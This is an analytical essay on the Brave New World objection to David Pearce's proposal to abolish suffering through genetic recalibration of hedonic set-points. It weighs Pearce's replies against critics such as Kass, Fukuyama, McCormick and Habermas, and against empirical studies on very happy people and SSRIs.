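# The Brave New World objection to David Pearce's abolitionist project, and his reply

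## What did David Pearce propose, and why is it called a Brave New World?

The abolitionist project is the British philosopher David Pearce's proposal to end all suffering, in humans and in other animals, chiefly by rewriting the genomes that make it possible. Pearce first set it out in a 1995 online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*. Three years later he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes the use of technology to overcome biological limits. Pearce considers ending pain the urgent part of the project. He also proposes going further with what he calls paradise-engineering, the use of biotechnology to create lasting well-being richer than anything people feel now.

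Many people object that Pearce's project would lead to the kind of society Aldous Huxley described in his novel *Brave New World* (1932), which keeps its citizens content with drugs and conditioning but sacrifices nearly everything Huxley's readers valued. This is called the Brave New World objection. Pearce replied in a 2000 essay, "Brave New World? A Defence of Paradise-Engineering", which is reprinted in his collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017).

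### Three ways to end suffering

Pearce starts from twin studies suggesting that each person has a partly inherited hedonic set-point, a level of well-being around which mood fluctuates over a lifetime. Good and bad events push people away from it, and feedback mechanisms known as the hedonic treadmill bring them back. If so, prosperity and social reform cannot abolish misery, because they change people's circumstances but not their set-points. In his clearest short account, HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of talks he gave at Oxford and elsewhere, Pearce doubts that even eternal youth and unlimited wealth would make people much happier, on average, than their hunter-gatherer ancestors. He admits that this is difficult to prove without sophisticated brain scanning and points to suicide rates instead, which are thin support for so large a claim. His project needs only the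 weaker claim that biology sets a limit on well-being that reform alone cannot raise.

He compares three ways past that limit. One is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward centres directly through implanted electrodes. It is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. Pearce still sets it aside, though he admits he may be dismissing it too quickly. Wireheads would not want to raise children, so natural selection would work against them. And because their pleasure stays the same whatever happens, their feelings carry no information about the world. Pearce thinks the human experiment would be over if everybody took up wireheading.

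Designer drugs look better to him. He means compounds that would give lifelong, high-functioning well-being, with users settling at a steady dose as smokers do with nicotine. He does not mean today's euphoriants, which set off the brain's own countermeasures, or what he calls the "shallow, opiated contentment of a Brave New World". He believes chemists can overcome the technical pitfalls but does not try to show it. He is put off by the need to give every child drug cocktails from birth and continue them for life.

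The remaining route, and the one Pearce prefers, is genetic change. Psychiatrists call a very small minority of people hyperthymic. These people are exceedingly happy by ordinary standards, energetic and productive without being manic, and they still respond to events. Pearce would use embryo screening and gene editing to make this temperament universal and then go beyond it, for instance by adding extra copies of the gene combinations that promote it. The hedonic treadmill would still return people to a baseline mood, but that baseline would be much higher. Eventually, even a person's worst moments would be above hedonic zero, the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant experience.

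Pearce calls this recalibration, and it appeals to him largely because it would preserve people's preferences and the rise and fall of their feelings. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could go on preferring Mozart. Differences between good and better feelings, which he calls "gradients of bliss", could steer behaviour as pain and pleasure do now. He also expects demand for it, since most parents want happy children. Nobody yet knows which genetic changes would achieve this. For his moral argument, he openly assumes that people will gain this kind of control over their emotions within a few centuries, and asks what they should then do with it.

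### Who has to agree with him

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who thinks preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness, but he insists that his supporters need not share this view. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, arrive at the same policy, which he sums up on HedWeb as "Bentham plus biotechnology". Buddhists already treat suffering as the central problem and can hardly object in principle to a method that works. People who care about satisfying preferences can accept recalibration because it leaves most preferences in place. To pluralists, who value art, friendship and justice alongside pleasure, he argues that anyone in agony, from a toothache for example, treats it as more pressing than the finer things in life, and that one's own agony matters no more than a stranger's.

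Bostrom has a similar view. In *The End of Suffering*, a 2006 article for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Power reports that Bostrom thinks the core idea does not depend on Pearce's utilitarianism, or even on believing that all suffering is bad, because so much suffering is plainly unnecessary and undeserved.

These arguments broaden the support, but they do not all support the same conclusion. The toothache example shows that we should relieve agony first, not that nobody should ever again feel restless, homesick or ashamed. Bostrom's version, taken alone, justifies eliminating only pointless suffering. The Brave New World objection applies to the further goal of eliminating all unpleasant feelings. Hardly anyone defends unbearable pain, but readers do miss longing, grief and discontent in Huxley's citizens.

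### Huxley's World State

The novel is set in the year 632 After Ford, in a World State run by ten Controllers. Hatcheries grow people in bottles and sort them into five castes, from the clever Alphas down to the Epsilons, whose brains technicians damage to make them fit for menial work. Nursery staff use electric shocks and loud noises to teach lower-caste infants to hate books, and recordings played to sleeping children teach each caste to love their place in society. Family life and romantic love are taboo.

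The Controllers ban subversive literature and hide the past. They have also frozen science, partly because machines that did the menial work would leave the lower castes with no role. Citizens take soma, a drug that banishes unpleasant feelings, for any unhappiness that remains. Riot police spray soma instead of tear gas. Citizens who become too individual to fit in go to live on remote islands.

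John, known as the Savage, grew up outside this system on a reservation in New Mexico. The World State repels him when he enters it, and he argues with Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, who defends comfort and stability. John claims "the right to be unhappy" and accepts the old age, disease, hunger, and fear of what tomorrow may bring that come with it.

### The objection as an argument

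People usually raise the objection in three words and leave the reasoning to the listener. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. The World State is a bad society, even though most of its citizens are content.
2. It is bad because its people are complacent, its culture has stagnated, its citizens are unfree, and their happiness is false.
3. Those defects come from engineering happiness. They are not accidents of Huxley's plot.
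4. The abolitionist project would engineer happiness for everyone.
5. So the project would produce a society with the same defects, and a bad one for the same reasons.

Pearce doesn't dispute premise 1; he calls the World State "a patently sub-standard utopia". Premise 4 simply describes his project. The objection depends almost entirely on premise 3.

Premise 2 also combines four separate charges. The first is that people who always feel well will become complacent and stop minding what is wrong in their own lives and in other people's. The second is that the culture will stagnate, because without discontent to drive it, it would produce no new science or serious art. The third is that people will lose their freedom, because whoever controls the drugs or the genes controls the people, and happy people will not resist. The fourth is that the happiness will be false, because a good feeling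 is worth little when it doesn't reflect anything good in a person's life. This last charge could hold even if the other three failed. A society could also lose its freedom and still be inventive, or stagnate while remaining free, so answering one charge does not answer the others.

This unease is common, though people seem to like the goal of happiness and distrust using a drug to reach it. Power cites polling for a BBC series in which 72% of respondents said they would refuse a legal drug that made them happy, even one with no side effects, but 81% wanted government to aim at the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth.

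### Kass and Fukuyama

Shortly after Pearce's essay, two prominent American writers, Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, used Huxley's *Brave New World* to argue against biotechnology in general. Neither was answering Pearce. Kass does not mention him in his essay "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls", and Fukuyama's bibliography has no entry for him. Their arguments still apply to his project, and in some ways they are harder to answer than the popular version of the objection.

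Kass (2003), who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics at the time, takes the usual complaints about safety, fairness and coercion seriously but does not think they are the central problem. He grants that Huxley's class system is deplorable, but asks whether anyone would want to live in that world even as an Alpha. He worries that many small choices, each of them defensible, will add up to sameness across society, "raising the floor but greatly lowering the ceiling of human possibility". He reads *Brave New World* as a warning of this, and suggests that the best one could then hope for might be pockets of difference like Huxley's islands.

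He also objects to engineered contentment for a single person who chooses it freely. He argues that shame, guilt and painful memories are fitting responses to bad things and help people avoid them in future. Pleasure without activity is a poor substitute for the activity itself, in his view, since no one wants the enjoyment of playing baseball without swinging the bat. He also holds that someone who cannot grieve has not loved. "An untroubled soul in a troubling world is a shrunken human being," he writes. In a separate essay on the novel, *Aldous Huxley Brave New World*, Kass says that modern medicine, with its compassionate war on disease and death, is leading the way towards Huxley's utopia, because he sees the danger in a good motive that nobody thinks to limit.

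In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) sets out to argue "that Huxley was right". He finds *Brave New World* more challenging than George Orwell's *1984*, because in Huxley's world no one is hurt and everyone gets what they want. Students are usually taught that what is wrong with this world is that its citizens are no longer human. Fukuyama recognizes that this leaves open why anyone should keep a set of emotions that evolution produced by accident, a question Pearce would also press. He answers that human nature is the source of our values and rights, so a technology that can change it puts both at risk. He wants governments to regulate biotechnology and ban a few practices outright, such as human cloning.

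Later in the book, Fukuyama criticises Pearce's central aim without naming him. He calls the goal of minimising suffering "very problematic" because the qualities people most admire, such as courage and compassion, are often responses to pain and death. He also expects medicine to keep offering trade-offs in which we relieve suffering but lose some genius, ambition or diversity. The point about trade-offs is serious, and evidence could bear on it. The point about admirable qualities doesn't show that we should preserve suffering, since we can admire firefighters' courage without wanting buildings to burn.

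Bostrom, a friendlier critic, raised the same worry. He told Power that all emotions, including jealousy and sadness, have a natural function, and that carelessly cutting them back could leave humanity in "a sterile Brave New World". He added that this outcome was not inevitable, and advised going slowly.

### Pearce's case against the novel

Pearce wrote in 2000, before these books appeared, so he was responding to the reflex itself. He complains that *Brave New World* has become "the false symbol for any regime of universal happiness". He says the reflex has delayed research, and that fear of state-sanctioned mood drugs leaves millions of people suffering in silence when existing medicines could help them. He does not document this harm. He goes through the World State's repellent features one at a time, including its stasis, castes and lovelessness, and compares each with what a well-designed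 biological paradise might offer. He argues that readers recoil because Huxley chose features "calculated to alienate his audience".

Pearce's best evidence that Huxley's world differs from his proposal is soma, which he likens to a tranquilliser or an opiate that numbs its users and leaves them open to propaganda. Lenina, one of the main characters, takes half a gramme to sit through a dull lecture and ends up thinking of nothing. Users develop tolerance, and John's mother, Linda, works up to twenty grammes a day and dies of an overdose. None of this resembles the high-functioning temperament that Pearce wants to create through genetic engineering. Huxley's biologists use their skill to manufacture inferiors, not to breed for happiness.

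The World State doesn't abolish suffering either. It gives infants electric shocks. Bernard Marx, a specialist in sleep-learning, is insecure and chronically discontented, and weeps at the thought of exile. His friend Helmholtz Watson writes propaganda and feels capable of something greater. Citizens need soma because they still have bad feelings. But Pearce's evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unhappy characters he cites are mostly misfits and outsiders, while Huxley's satire targets the contented majority. Pearce himself says elsewhere in the essay that the citizens are "typically happy rather than depressed".

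Pearce concedes that Huxley was writing satire, not prophecy, and that treating the novel as bad futurology might seem to miss the point. He calls Huxley a deeply humane man and notes that his view of drugs softened. In *Island* (1962), Huxley drew on his own experiences with mescaline and LSD to describe a utopia he meant seriously. By then, at least, he did not think that using drugs to help people be happy must lead to the World State. Pearce can take little else from *Island*, because he considers psychedelics far too unpredictable for his own purposes.

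These points show that the inference from the novel fails. Castes, conditioning, censorship and a stupefying drug are enough to explain why the World State is servile and dull, so the story gives no reason to blame happiness itself. Citing the book's title alone therefore doesn't refute the proposal. But premise 3 can be true even if the novel is no evidence for it. Engineered well-being might still breed complacency or make people easy to rule in some way Huxley never described.

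If the novel is satire and not a forecast, as already conceded, soma's side effects don't matter, because a reader can imagine the drug without them and ask the same question. Kass imagines a good euphoriant that causes no hangovers or liver damage, and his objection still applies. Pearce says that he is exploring what might happen if things "go right". An essay can reasonably do that, but a best case doesn't show what is likely. To reject premise 3 outright, he needs evidence about how very happy people actually behave.

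## Would people engineered to be happy stop caring and stop progressing?

Pearce's answer to the charges of complacency and stagnation starts from the claim that people respond to differences in how they feel. A walker moves into the shade because it feels better than the sun, and a writer keeps revising because the new version pleases her more than the old one. If the comparison determines the choice, then raising both feelings by the same amount should leave the choice unchanged. This is why Pearce wants to recalibrate the set-point rather than give everyone a constant high.

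### Keeping the gaps

An example with invented numbers, which are not Pearce's, makes the idea easier to check. Suppose a woman rates three days on a scale where zero is neutral. She quarrels with a friend on the first day, nothing much happens on the second, and her work goes well on the third.

| | Quarrel | Dull day | Good day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −6 | −1 | +4 |
| Set-point raised by 16 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
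| Drug sets every day to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Set-point raised, gaps cut to a tenth | 14.5 | 15 | 15.5 |

Raising her set-point by 16 keeps the order of the days and the five-point gaps between them. She now feels good even on the day of the quarrel, but it is still her worst day, and making peace would still improve things. The drug also makes her happier than before on all three days, but she can no longer tell from her feelings which went badly.

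The bottom row also keeps the order, but that may not be enough, because moods drift for no reason too. If that drift has a standard deviation of one point a day, the day of the quarrel will feel better than the dull day more than a third of the time. With five-point gaps, the same drift would reverse the two days about once in 5,000 times. So recalibration has to preserve the size of the differences as well as their order.

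If anything, Pearce seems to want a wider range of feeling. In *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering* (2019), a Sentience Research interview, he puts today's human range at roughly −10 to +10 and imagines descendants who live between +70 and +100, a spread of 30 points instead of 20. The figures are schematic, and nobody knows whether a brain could distinguish so many degrees of pleasure.

When Vanity Fair (2007) asked whether people still striving for greater bliss would feel relatively unhappy, Pearce pointed to chronic depression. Severely depressed people have better and worse days, but even their better days aren't happy. He thinks extremely happy people could likewise have worse days that are still far better than anything people normally feel now. This analogy is a good reply to the idea that pleasure exists only by contrast with pain.

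The hedonic treadmill would also have to keep working, or people's moods would stop tracking events. The blogger reductholism, in *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project*, observes that Pearce blurs the distinction between the treadmill and the set-point when he talks of "recalibrating the hedonic treadmill", since he needs to move the set-point.

### Does zero matter?

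Adding 16 to everything is harmless only if nothing special happens at zero. Water freezes at zero on a Celsius thermometer, and the zero between pain and pleasure might matter too. Pain interrupts whatever a person is doing and is very hard to ignore, and a slightly smaller pleasure might not have the same effect on someone with her hand on a hot stove.

Pearce answers this objection in HedWeb's *Objections*, his replies to critics of *The Hedonistic Imperative*, by proposing "functional analogues" of pain and distress, states that do the same job in the brain without hurting. He notes that engineers already build robots that avoid damage and, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing. In The World Transformed's *High-Tech Jainism* (2014), he proposes making the change in stages. Parents would first choose versions of the SCN9A gene that reduce sensitivity to pain without removing it, since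 people born unable to feel pain are in constant danger. Later, "smart prostheses" would take over detecting harm.

The robots show that a machine can avoid damage without suffering, but Pearce admits in HedWeb's *Objections* that nobody can simply extrapolate from them to human brains. He also allows that some felt unpleasantness might prove "functionally indispensable" for certain acts of judgement or self-examination, and says his project would then appeal to fewer people. This is a large admission, because critics who worry about complacency are mostly thinking of judgement and self-examination, not physical damage.

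*Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective*, an anonymous academic's paper hosted on Pearce's site, questions whether gradients of bliss alone could motivate living beings. It proposes an "Abolitionism light" that would end unbearable suffering and despair but keep as much sensitivity to pain as people need to look after themselves. On present knowledge, this is easier to defend than the full project, and it would still remove most of what makes suffering an urgent problem.

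### Dopamine and the restless happy

Pearce expects happy people to do more than people do now. In the "Stasis" section of HedWeb's *Brave New World?*, his essay on Huxley's novel, he argues that better dopamine function strengthens the sense that there are things to be done and widens the range of things a person finds rewarding. Someone who enjoys more kinds of activity is less likely to get stuck in a rut, so a happy society should become more varied. He associates ruts with depression and the learned helplessness that comes with it.

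As evidence, he says that everything speeds up around people who are mildly hypomanic, meaning elated and energetic but short of full mania. He adds that armies on both sides of the Second World War gave their troops amphetamines, which made them neither gentler nor dumber. These examples refute the idea that any chemical lift must sedate people. But they are poor models for a good society, and Pearce himself warns that uncontrolled euphoria doesn't produce great science. He thinks scientists would still need some analogue of the sense that things are going wrong, to keep their critical judgement sharp.

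The larger difficulty is that dopamine and happiness are different things. Pearce told Vanity Fair that research links dopamine to "wanting" and the brain's mu opioid receptors to "liking". Designers would have to balance the two, which nobody yet knows how to do, and too much dopamine can be unpleasant. The distinction helps Pearce against Huxley because it means contentment need not reduce drive. But it also means he can't claim that happiness itself produces drive. A population engineered mainly for liking might be as placid as Huxley's citizens, while too much emphasis on wanting might make people busy and miserable.

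Pearce says a lifetime of happiness could not be boring once the chemistry of boredom had gone. That is true, but boredom also pushes people to try something else. Without it, new things would have to feel enough better than familiar ones to make people try them, so the argument again depends on the size of that difference.

Pearce thinks that most scientific discoveries still lie ahead. In *High-Tech Jainism*, he argues that secure well-being would make it safe to explore states of consciousness that are now too frightening for most people, and he expects a "knowledge explosion" to follow. He has less to offer on art. In *Brave New World?*, he raises the possibility that blissful artists would be fooling themselves about the quality of their work, but says that the question needs a treatise and that people as unhappy as we are couldn't judge the result anyway. He may be right, but this gives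 a doubter no reason to expect good art.

### How very happy people behave

Better evidence would come from people who are already very happy. In *High-Tech Jainism*, Pearce suggests case studies of hyperthymic people and says there is no evidence that empathy, intellect or good character are rarer among them than among depressives. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a lack of evidence means little until someone has looked for it, and because depressives are the wrong comparison. The worry is that very happy people might do worse than people of ordinary mood. Pearce's footnote to the sentence begins "But see" and cites a book on manic-depressive illness and the artistic temperament.

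*The Optimum Level of Well-Being* (Oishi, Diener and Lucas, 2007) examined whether people in the general population can be too happy. Its largest source was the World Values Survey, in which 118,519 people from 96 countries and regions rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. Income, education and political activity all peaked at 8 or 9 and fell at 10. Men who rated their lives 8 had taken part in an average of 0.87 of five kinds of political action, such as signing a petition or joining a boycott. For men at 10 the average was 0.67, about the same as for men at 6. But the most satisfied people volunteered the most, though among men the least satisfied came second.

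They found something similar among 193 students at the University of Illinois, who reported their emotions daily for about seven weeks. The second-happiest group had the best grades, averaging 4.1 on a five-point scale against 3.8 for the happiest. The happiest group had the most close friends, energy and self-confidence, but it included only 25 students.

One of their longer studies bears more directly on the charge of complacency. People who entered mostly elite American colleges in 1976 rated their own cheerfulness and reported their incomes 19 years later. Those who had rated themselves above average in cheerfulness earned $66,144, compared with $62,681 for the most cheerful tenth and $54,318 for the least cheerful tenth. The drop at the top appeared among people from poor families, while among those from rich families the most cheerful earned the most. Oishi and colleagues suggest that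 cheerfulness in a harsh environment may leave people content with conditions they would do better to change.

Pearce has a partial defence. A person who rates her life 10 out of 10 is judging that it needs no improvement, and recalibration aims to make people feel better without changing that judgement. But when Oishi and colleagues sorted the Illinois students by their daily emotions, the happiest still had slightly lower grades than the group below them. The researchers stress that they are not calling great happiness bad, since very happy people still tend to do better than those in the middle.

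Kushlev, Drummond and colleagues, in *Do happy people care about society's problems?* (2020), tested the complacency charge directly, under the name of the "Pollyanna hypothesis". They ran three studies:

- They surveyed 320 students at the University of Virginia, three months after the far-right rallies in Charlottesville in 2017. Students who had felt more positive emotion over the past month were more interested in joining a group to support peers facing intolerance (a correlation of 0.14). They had not taken more action already and did not plan to take more.
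- They asked 544 Americans to pick a social, political or environmental issue that worried them. Happier people had done slightly more about it (0.09) and were likelier to sign up for a newsletter (0.10). People who often felt bad in general had done less (−0.12).
- They used answers from about 1,430 people in a representative American survey from 2010. Very happy people did the most for the environment in daily life, although unhappy people worried more about the climate. Once the researchers allowed for age, sex, income and education, the very happy no longer differed reliably from the unhappy, but they still did more than the middling group.

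These effects are tiny, since a correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. Still, if happiness strongly tended to make people indifferent, that should have shown up, and it didn't. *Subjective Well-Being and Prosociality Around the Globe* (Kushlev, Radosic and Diener, 2021) found the same pattern for generosity in a much larger sample. Among 1,797,630 people in 163 countries, happier people gave more time and money to others.

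One result, however, is awkward for Pearce. In the study where people chose their own issue, the best predictor of past action was how bad they felt about that issue (0.17). Happier people felt worse about it than others, and this distress accounted for about a quarter of the link between their good mood and what they had done. They still felt anger or worry about a particular issue, though they seem to have been cheerful in general. That supports making more people hyperthymic, but not removing the capacity to be upset, as the full abolitionist project would, unless a painless analogue of anger worked just as well.

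This research can't settle what engineered happiness would do. Helping others may make people happy, or money and free time may make them both happy and helpful. Nobody in these studies had their temperament changed, and even the happiest could still feel grief, shame and physical pain. The surveys don't cover a population that never felt worse than neutral.

### McCormick's reply

Charles McCormick answered Pearce's essay in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, which appears on Pearce's Huxley site. He argues that Huxley's warning would still apply even if the technology worked, everyone could have it and nobody used it to preserve the social order. Unhappy people often lead social change, he says, because they are the ones who feel what is wrong, and empathy requires some experience of difficulty and pain. He adds that people who can have perfect experiences on demand may lose interest in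 the real world, which is duller and messier.

The surveys count against a simple version of McCormick's point about social change, since generally unhappy people had done less about the issues that worried them. But he is mainly talking about people hurt by an injustice, and the finding about distress over a particular issue supports him. Pearce could say that a world without suffering would leave reformers little to do. That reply would not apply during the transition, when some people would be blissful and others still miserable, and the miserable would depend on the blissful to notice their suffering.

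Pearce replies that engineers could increase empathy. In *Brave New World?* he argues that drugs and genes could make people kinder as well as happier, and could help them act on principles they already hold but are too weak-willed to follow. His model is MDMA, or ecstasy, which briefly makes many users warm and open, though he says it is toxic to the brain. He was more cautious with Vanity Fair, calling it "much more controversial" whether our descendants will be nicer. He said a wholly selfish form of bliss is possible, though he doesn't find it attractive.

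This addresses the wish to help others but not the knowledge of what they are going through. A doctor can treat kidney stones without having had one, but she has felt some kind of pain and can imagine worse. Someone who had never felt anything below +70 would have to learn that pain matters, much as a person blind from birth has to learn about colour. That person might act on the knowledge reliably, but Pearce doesn't explain how they would come to understand pain.

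Pearce has the most trouble with the worry that happy people would retreat into virtual worlds, because McCormick can quote him in support of it. Pearce predicts in the essay that virtual reality combined with drugs is "likely to eclipse anything else on offer", and that any virtual world will be able to seem as real as its user likes. He mentions in passing that our descendants might spend their whole lives there. He also warns that people absorbed in virtual worlds would lose track of the physical one that keeps them alive. He asks whether it can ever be safe to be "totally nice and totally happy", but leaves the question for another book.

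Pearce gave a better reply in *High-Tech Jainism* (2014), where he calls the choice between gritty reality and blissful delusion a false dilemma, because recalibrated people could have both realism and happiness. They could, but gradients of bliss would not make them choose realism. Gradients steer people towards whatever feels best, so if an invented world feels better than the real one, they will steer people into it.

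### Happy and still stuck

Pearce has made several of these points himself. When Aron Vallinder (2011) interviewed him for a Swedish transhumanist magazine, he said that uniform bliss would bring stagnation, with a loss of insight, motivation and social responsibility, and that humanity might then "lock itself into a Brave New World". He therefore accepts Huxley's warning about this kind of engineered happiness, and his defence depends on avoiding it. He did not rule out uniform bliss permanently, saying only that people should do nothing irrevocable until they understood the consequences.

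In 2019 Pearce told Sentience Research that a society without suffering could get trapped in what mathematicians call a "local maximum", where life is merely wonderful when it could have been sublime. For example, a climber in fog who only ever steps uphill will stop at the top of the first hill, even if there is a mountain across the valley. Pearce says this danger is hardly imminent, given how bad things are now, and he's right that reducing suffering comes first. But the risk applies to gradients as well, because following them is how the climber gets stuck. Dissatisfaction is one of the things that now drives people to leave what they have and look for something better. A happy society would need a substitute for it, such as curiosity strong enough to make people accept a period of feeling less good.

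His most damaging example is an advanced alien civilisation living on gradients of bliss. In the 2011 interview, he asked whether humans should urge it to bring back misery, and thought its members would find the suggestion psychotic. He changed the story three years later in *High-Tech Jainism*. The civilisation has abolished ageing, disease and all unpleasant experience, but it has made an "ethically catastrophic mistake" by turning inwards too soon, when it could have rescued the suffering animals and humans on Earth.

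Pearce calls the example probably fanciful because he suspects that we are alone in the observable universe, but he was still discussing rescue missions, now driven by AI, in a 2026 talk on HedWeb. The example matters here because the aliens have the recalibrated minds he recommends, not drugged or uniformly blissful ones, and they still fail to care about anyone outside their own world, much as McCormick feared. Pearce proposes that a happy civilisation should not forget about suffering until it understands the universe well enough to know whether any is left, and should perhaps stop making itself happier in the meantime. Its members would have to choose to do this, because a higher set-point would not ensure that they did.

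## Would engineered happiness cost people their freedom?

People may fear for their freedom in a happy world for any of three reasons. Someone might make them happy against their will. Happiness might make them easier to rule, even if they had chosen it. Or other people might choose their temperament before they were born, without their consent. Pearce answers each worry, but his answers are not all consistent with one another.

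### The right to be unhappy

Most readers side with the Savage when he claims the right to be unhappy, and Pearce admits in HedWeb's *Brave New World?* that he sympathises. But he says the argument against chemical enslavement "cuts both ways", because people should also have "the right not to be unhappy". He adds that the right to be unhappy is in no immediate danger.

Among adults the two rights are compatible, since one woman can take an antidepressant while her neighbour refuses it. The neighbour's right is currently much more secure, because anyone can refuse a treatment but many depressed people cannot find one that works. This is a good answer to the worry that officials would force pills on unwilling adults.

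Children are a harder case. Pearce says that once suffering is optional, "we shouldn't force our toxic legacy wetware on others", meaning brains built from unedited genes. But people can force their genes only on their own children. If a child has a right not to be unhappy, parents who refuse editing may be violating it, much as parents do when they refuse a blood transfusion for a sick child, and courts overrule such parents. Pearce's reversal would then leave the Savage free to be unhappy himself, but not to have children with unedited genes.

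### Are happy people easier to rule?

Pearce thinks unhappy people are more obedient because they are more open to brainwashing than happy, resilient people. He points out that the drugs authorities use to subdue people tend to make them feel worse. His example is chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine. High doses of such drugs dull the mind and weaken the will, and he says some prison systems use them widely. He also draws on rank theory, which holds that low mood evolved partly to make the losers of a contest give in.

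Genetic changes would leave people less dependent on their government than drugs would. A government that hands out soma can also withhold it, and Lenina feels ill when hers runs out. Nobody can withhold a high happiness set-point from a person born with one, and threats of pain lose their force against someone who cannot suffer. But Pearce also mentions "serenics", drugs that armies and pharmaceutical companies have studied for their calming effect, "ideally on the enemy". Some drugs may therefore pacify people, and the risk to freedom depends largely on who chooses them.

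His most direct evidence comes from selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac. He says that rats and monkeys on SSRIs climb the pecking order or leave it altogether, and "just stop letting themselves be messed around". He concedes that this argument "isn't decisive", that humans are not rats, and that nobody had yet done properly controlled studies in people.

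The monkey evidence comes from *Serotonergic mechanisms promote dominance acquisition in adult male vervet monkeys* (Raleigh et al., 1991), which studied 12 groups with three adult males in each. The researchers removed the dominant male from each group and picked one of the other two at random. Half of the chosen monkeys received tryptophan or fluoxetine (Prozac), which raised serotonin activity, and half received a drug that lowered it. In a second round, each monkey got the opposite treatment. All 12 became dominant when they took tryptophan or fluoxetine. When they took a drug that lowered serotonin activity, their untreated companions became dominant.

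The result was unusually clear for an animal experiment, but the medicated monkeys rose to the top after the researchers had removed the old leader, and he regained his rank each time he was brought back. Pearce needs evidence that subjects would stand up to a ruler already in power, and these monkeys didn't do that. The hierarchy also remained, with the medicated monkeys at the top. If both males in a group had taken fluoxetine, one would presumably still have ranked below the other.

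A small human trial has since given Pearce some support. Tse and Bond (2002), in *Serotonergic intervention affects both social dominance and affiliative behaviour*, gave ten healthy volunteers two weeks of the SSRI citalopram and two weeks of placebo. Neither the volunteers nor their flatmates knew which was being taken. The flatmates rated the volunteers as significantly less submissive on citalopram. In a game with a stranger, the volunteers on citalopram also awarded themselves fewer points and sent more cooperative messages. This is close to the temperament Pearce hopes for, firm without being domineering. But the trial was very small, and people who are less submissive with a flatmate may still obey the police.

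Later research shows that the same drugs can also have less welcome effects on learning. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave 32 people the SSRI escitalopram and 34 people a placebo for about 26 days. On two learning tasks, the results of earlier choices influenced the escitalopram group less. In one task, that group was less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. In a brain-imaging study of 64 volunteers, *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025), the drug reduced learning from punishment.

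Langley and colleagues suggest that this may be the "blunting" many patients describe, in which good and bad feelings both lose their intensity. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, a review by De las Cuevas (2026), puts typical estimates at about 40% to over 60% of people on antidepressants. One survey of 1,829 users found blunting in about 60%, and a later one of 953 users found it in 71%. These figures may be too high, because people with a complaint are more likely to answer such surveys, and doctors can't always tell blunting from depression that has not fully lifted. Some patients find the blunting a relief.

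Recalibration has to preserve the differences between better and worse feelings, but SSRIs seem to shrink them. Pearce partly recognises this, since earlier in the same essay he compares soma to "a psychic anaesthetising SSRI like Prozac". He therefore uses SSRIs as a model of both numbness and defiance. Both could be true, because a person might become less submissive and less easily moved at the same time. But SSRIs are then a poor test of whether happy people resist control. There is little sign that they made the healthy volunteers happier, and the only difference Langley and colleagues report on their questionnaires was worse sexual function. The survey finding that political activity peaks just below the highest level of life satisfaction is more relevant, and it counts mildly against him.

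### Who chooses a child's temperament?

Pearce expects parents to make this choice. He argues that once they can select their children's genes and foresee the effects, deliberate selection will replace natural selection, and few parents will want a gloomy or cruel child. In the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he said that people could raise their set-points and still keep their values, relationships and preferences, so nobody would have to accept someone else's idea of paradise. Parents who raise a child's set-point don't choose her occupation, unlike the World State's Predestinators, officials who assign each citizen's place in society before birth.

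Pearce describes an adult who wakes up tomorrow in a much better mood and still loves the same people and music. He calls this "the homely story I tell a conservative audience" and says that in practice the change would transform life beyond our imagination. The story also doesn't fit an embryo, which has no values to leave intact. And Pearce wants to edit more than mood. In *Brave New World?* he looks forward to removing from the genome the tendency to dominate others. However attractive that may be, it is a decision about what sort of person the child will be.

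The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to this kind of decision in *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003. He reasons that children can argue with their upbringing and reject it as adults, but they can't do the same with their genes. A woman who learns that her parents designed her character may no longer be able to see herself as the sole author of her life. She also stands in an unequal relation to them that she can never reverse, and Habermas thinks a society of free and equal people depends on nobody having that kind of power over anyone else. He makes an exception for preventing grave illness, where parents can safely presume that the child would agree.

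Nobody chooses their natural set-point either, and some people get a terrible one. Habermas would answer that bad luck differs from another person's plan. That distinction matters less to someone who has spent her life depressed, and his own exception seems to cover her, since almost anyone would agree in advance to escape severe depression or unbearable pain. Parents can't presume the same agreement to a life without grief or shame, because many thoughtful people say they would refuse one. Asking the child later wouldn't settle it, since someone built to feel wonderful will probably approve of having been built that way, though ordinary people's approval of their own natures has the same weakness.

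McCormick asks who will "write the map that determines our genetic makeup". Even if parents choose, he expects them to follow fashion and institutions to influence them in the name of the common good. People already use surgery and skin lighteners to approach a dominant ideal of beauty, and genetic engineering would let them impose that ideal on their children. Happiness is a less prejudiced goal than pale skin, but the same clinics could sell both, and millions of parents choosing separately could end up with very similar children.

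He also doubts that everyone would benefit. He says new treatments reach everyone only when withholding them is costly or dangerous, or once they are cheap and richer patients have moved on to something better. Happiness for all would therefore need what he calls "a socialism of the best medical/technical advances", and he sees no sign that Pearce is proposing one. A gap in set-points might be worse than a gap in income, because the better-off group would be born with more confidence and energy as well as more money.

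His remaining charge is that people who understand cruelty but cannot commit it have lost their free will. This seems wrong as it stands, because most people could not bring themselves to torture a child, and nobody thinks they are less free for it. Pearce argues that editing could even add to freedom by letting people become the kind of person they already want to be. A better, more practical worry is that people unable to hurt anyone might also be unable to fight off someone who can. Pearce shares this concern, writing that a population living in "ecstasy-like states of loving empathy and trust" would be more vulnerable to "genetic cavemen". That is hard to reconcile with his claim that happy people are difficult to control.

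### Embryo editing in 2026

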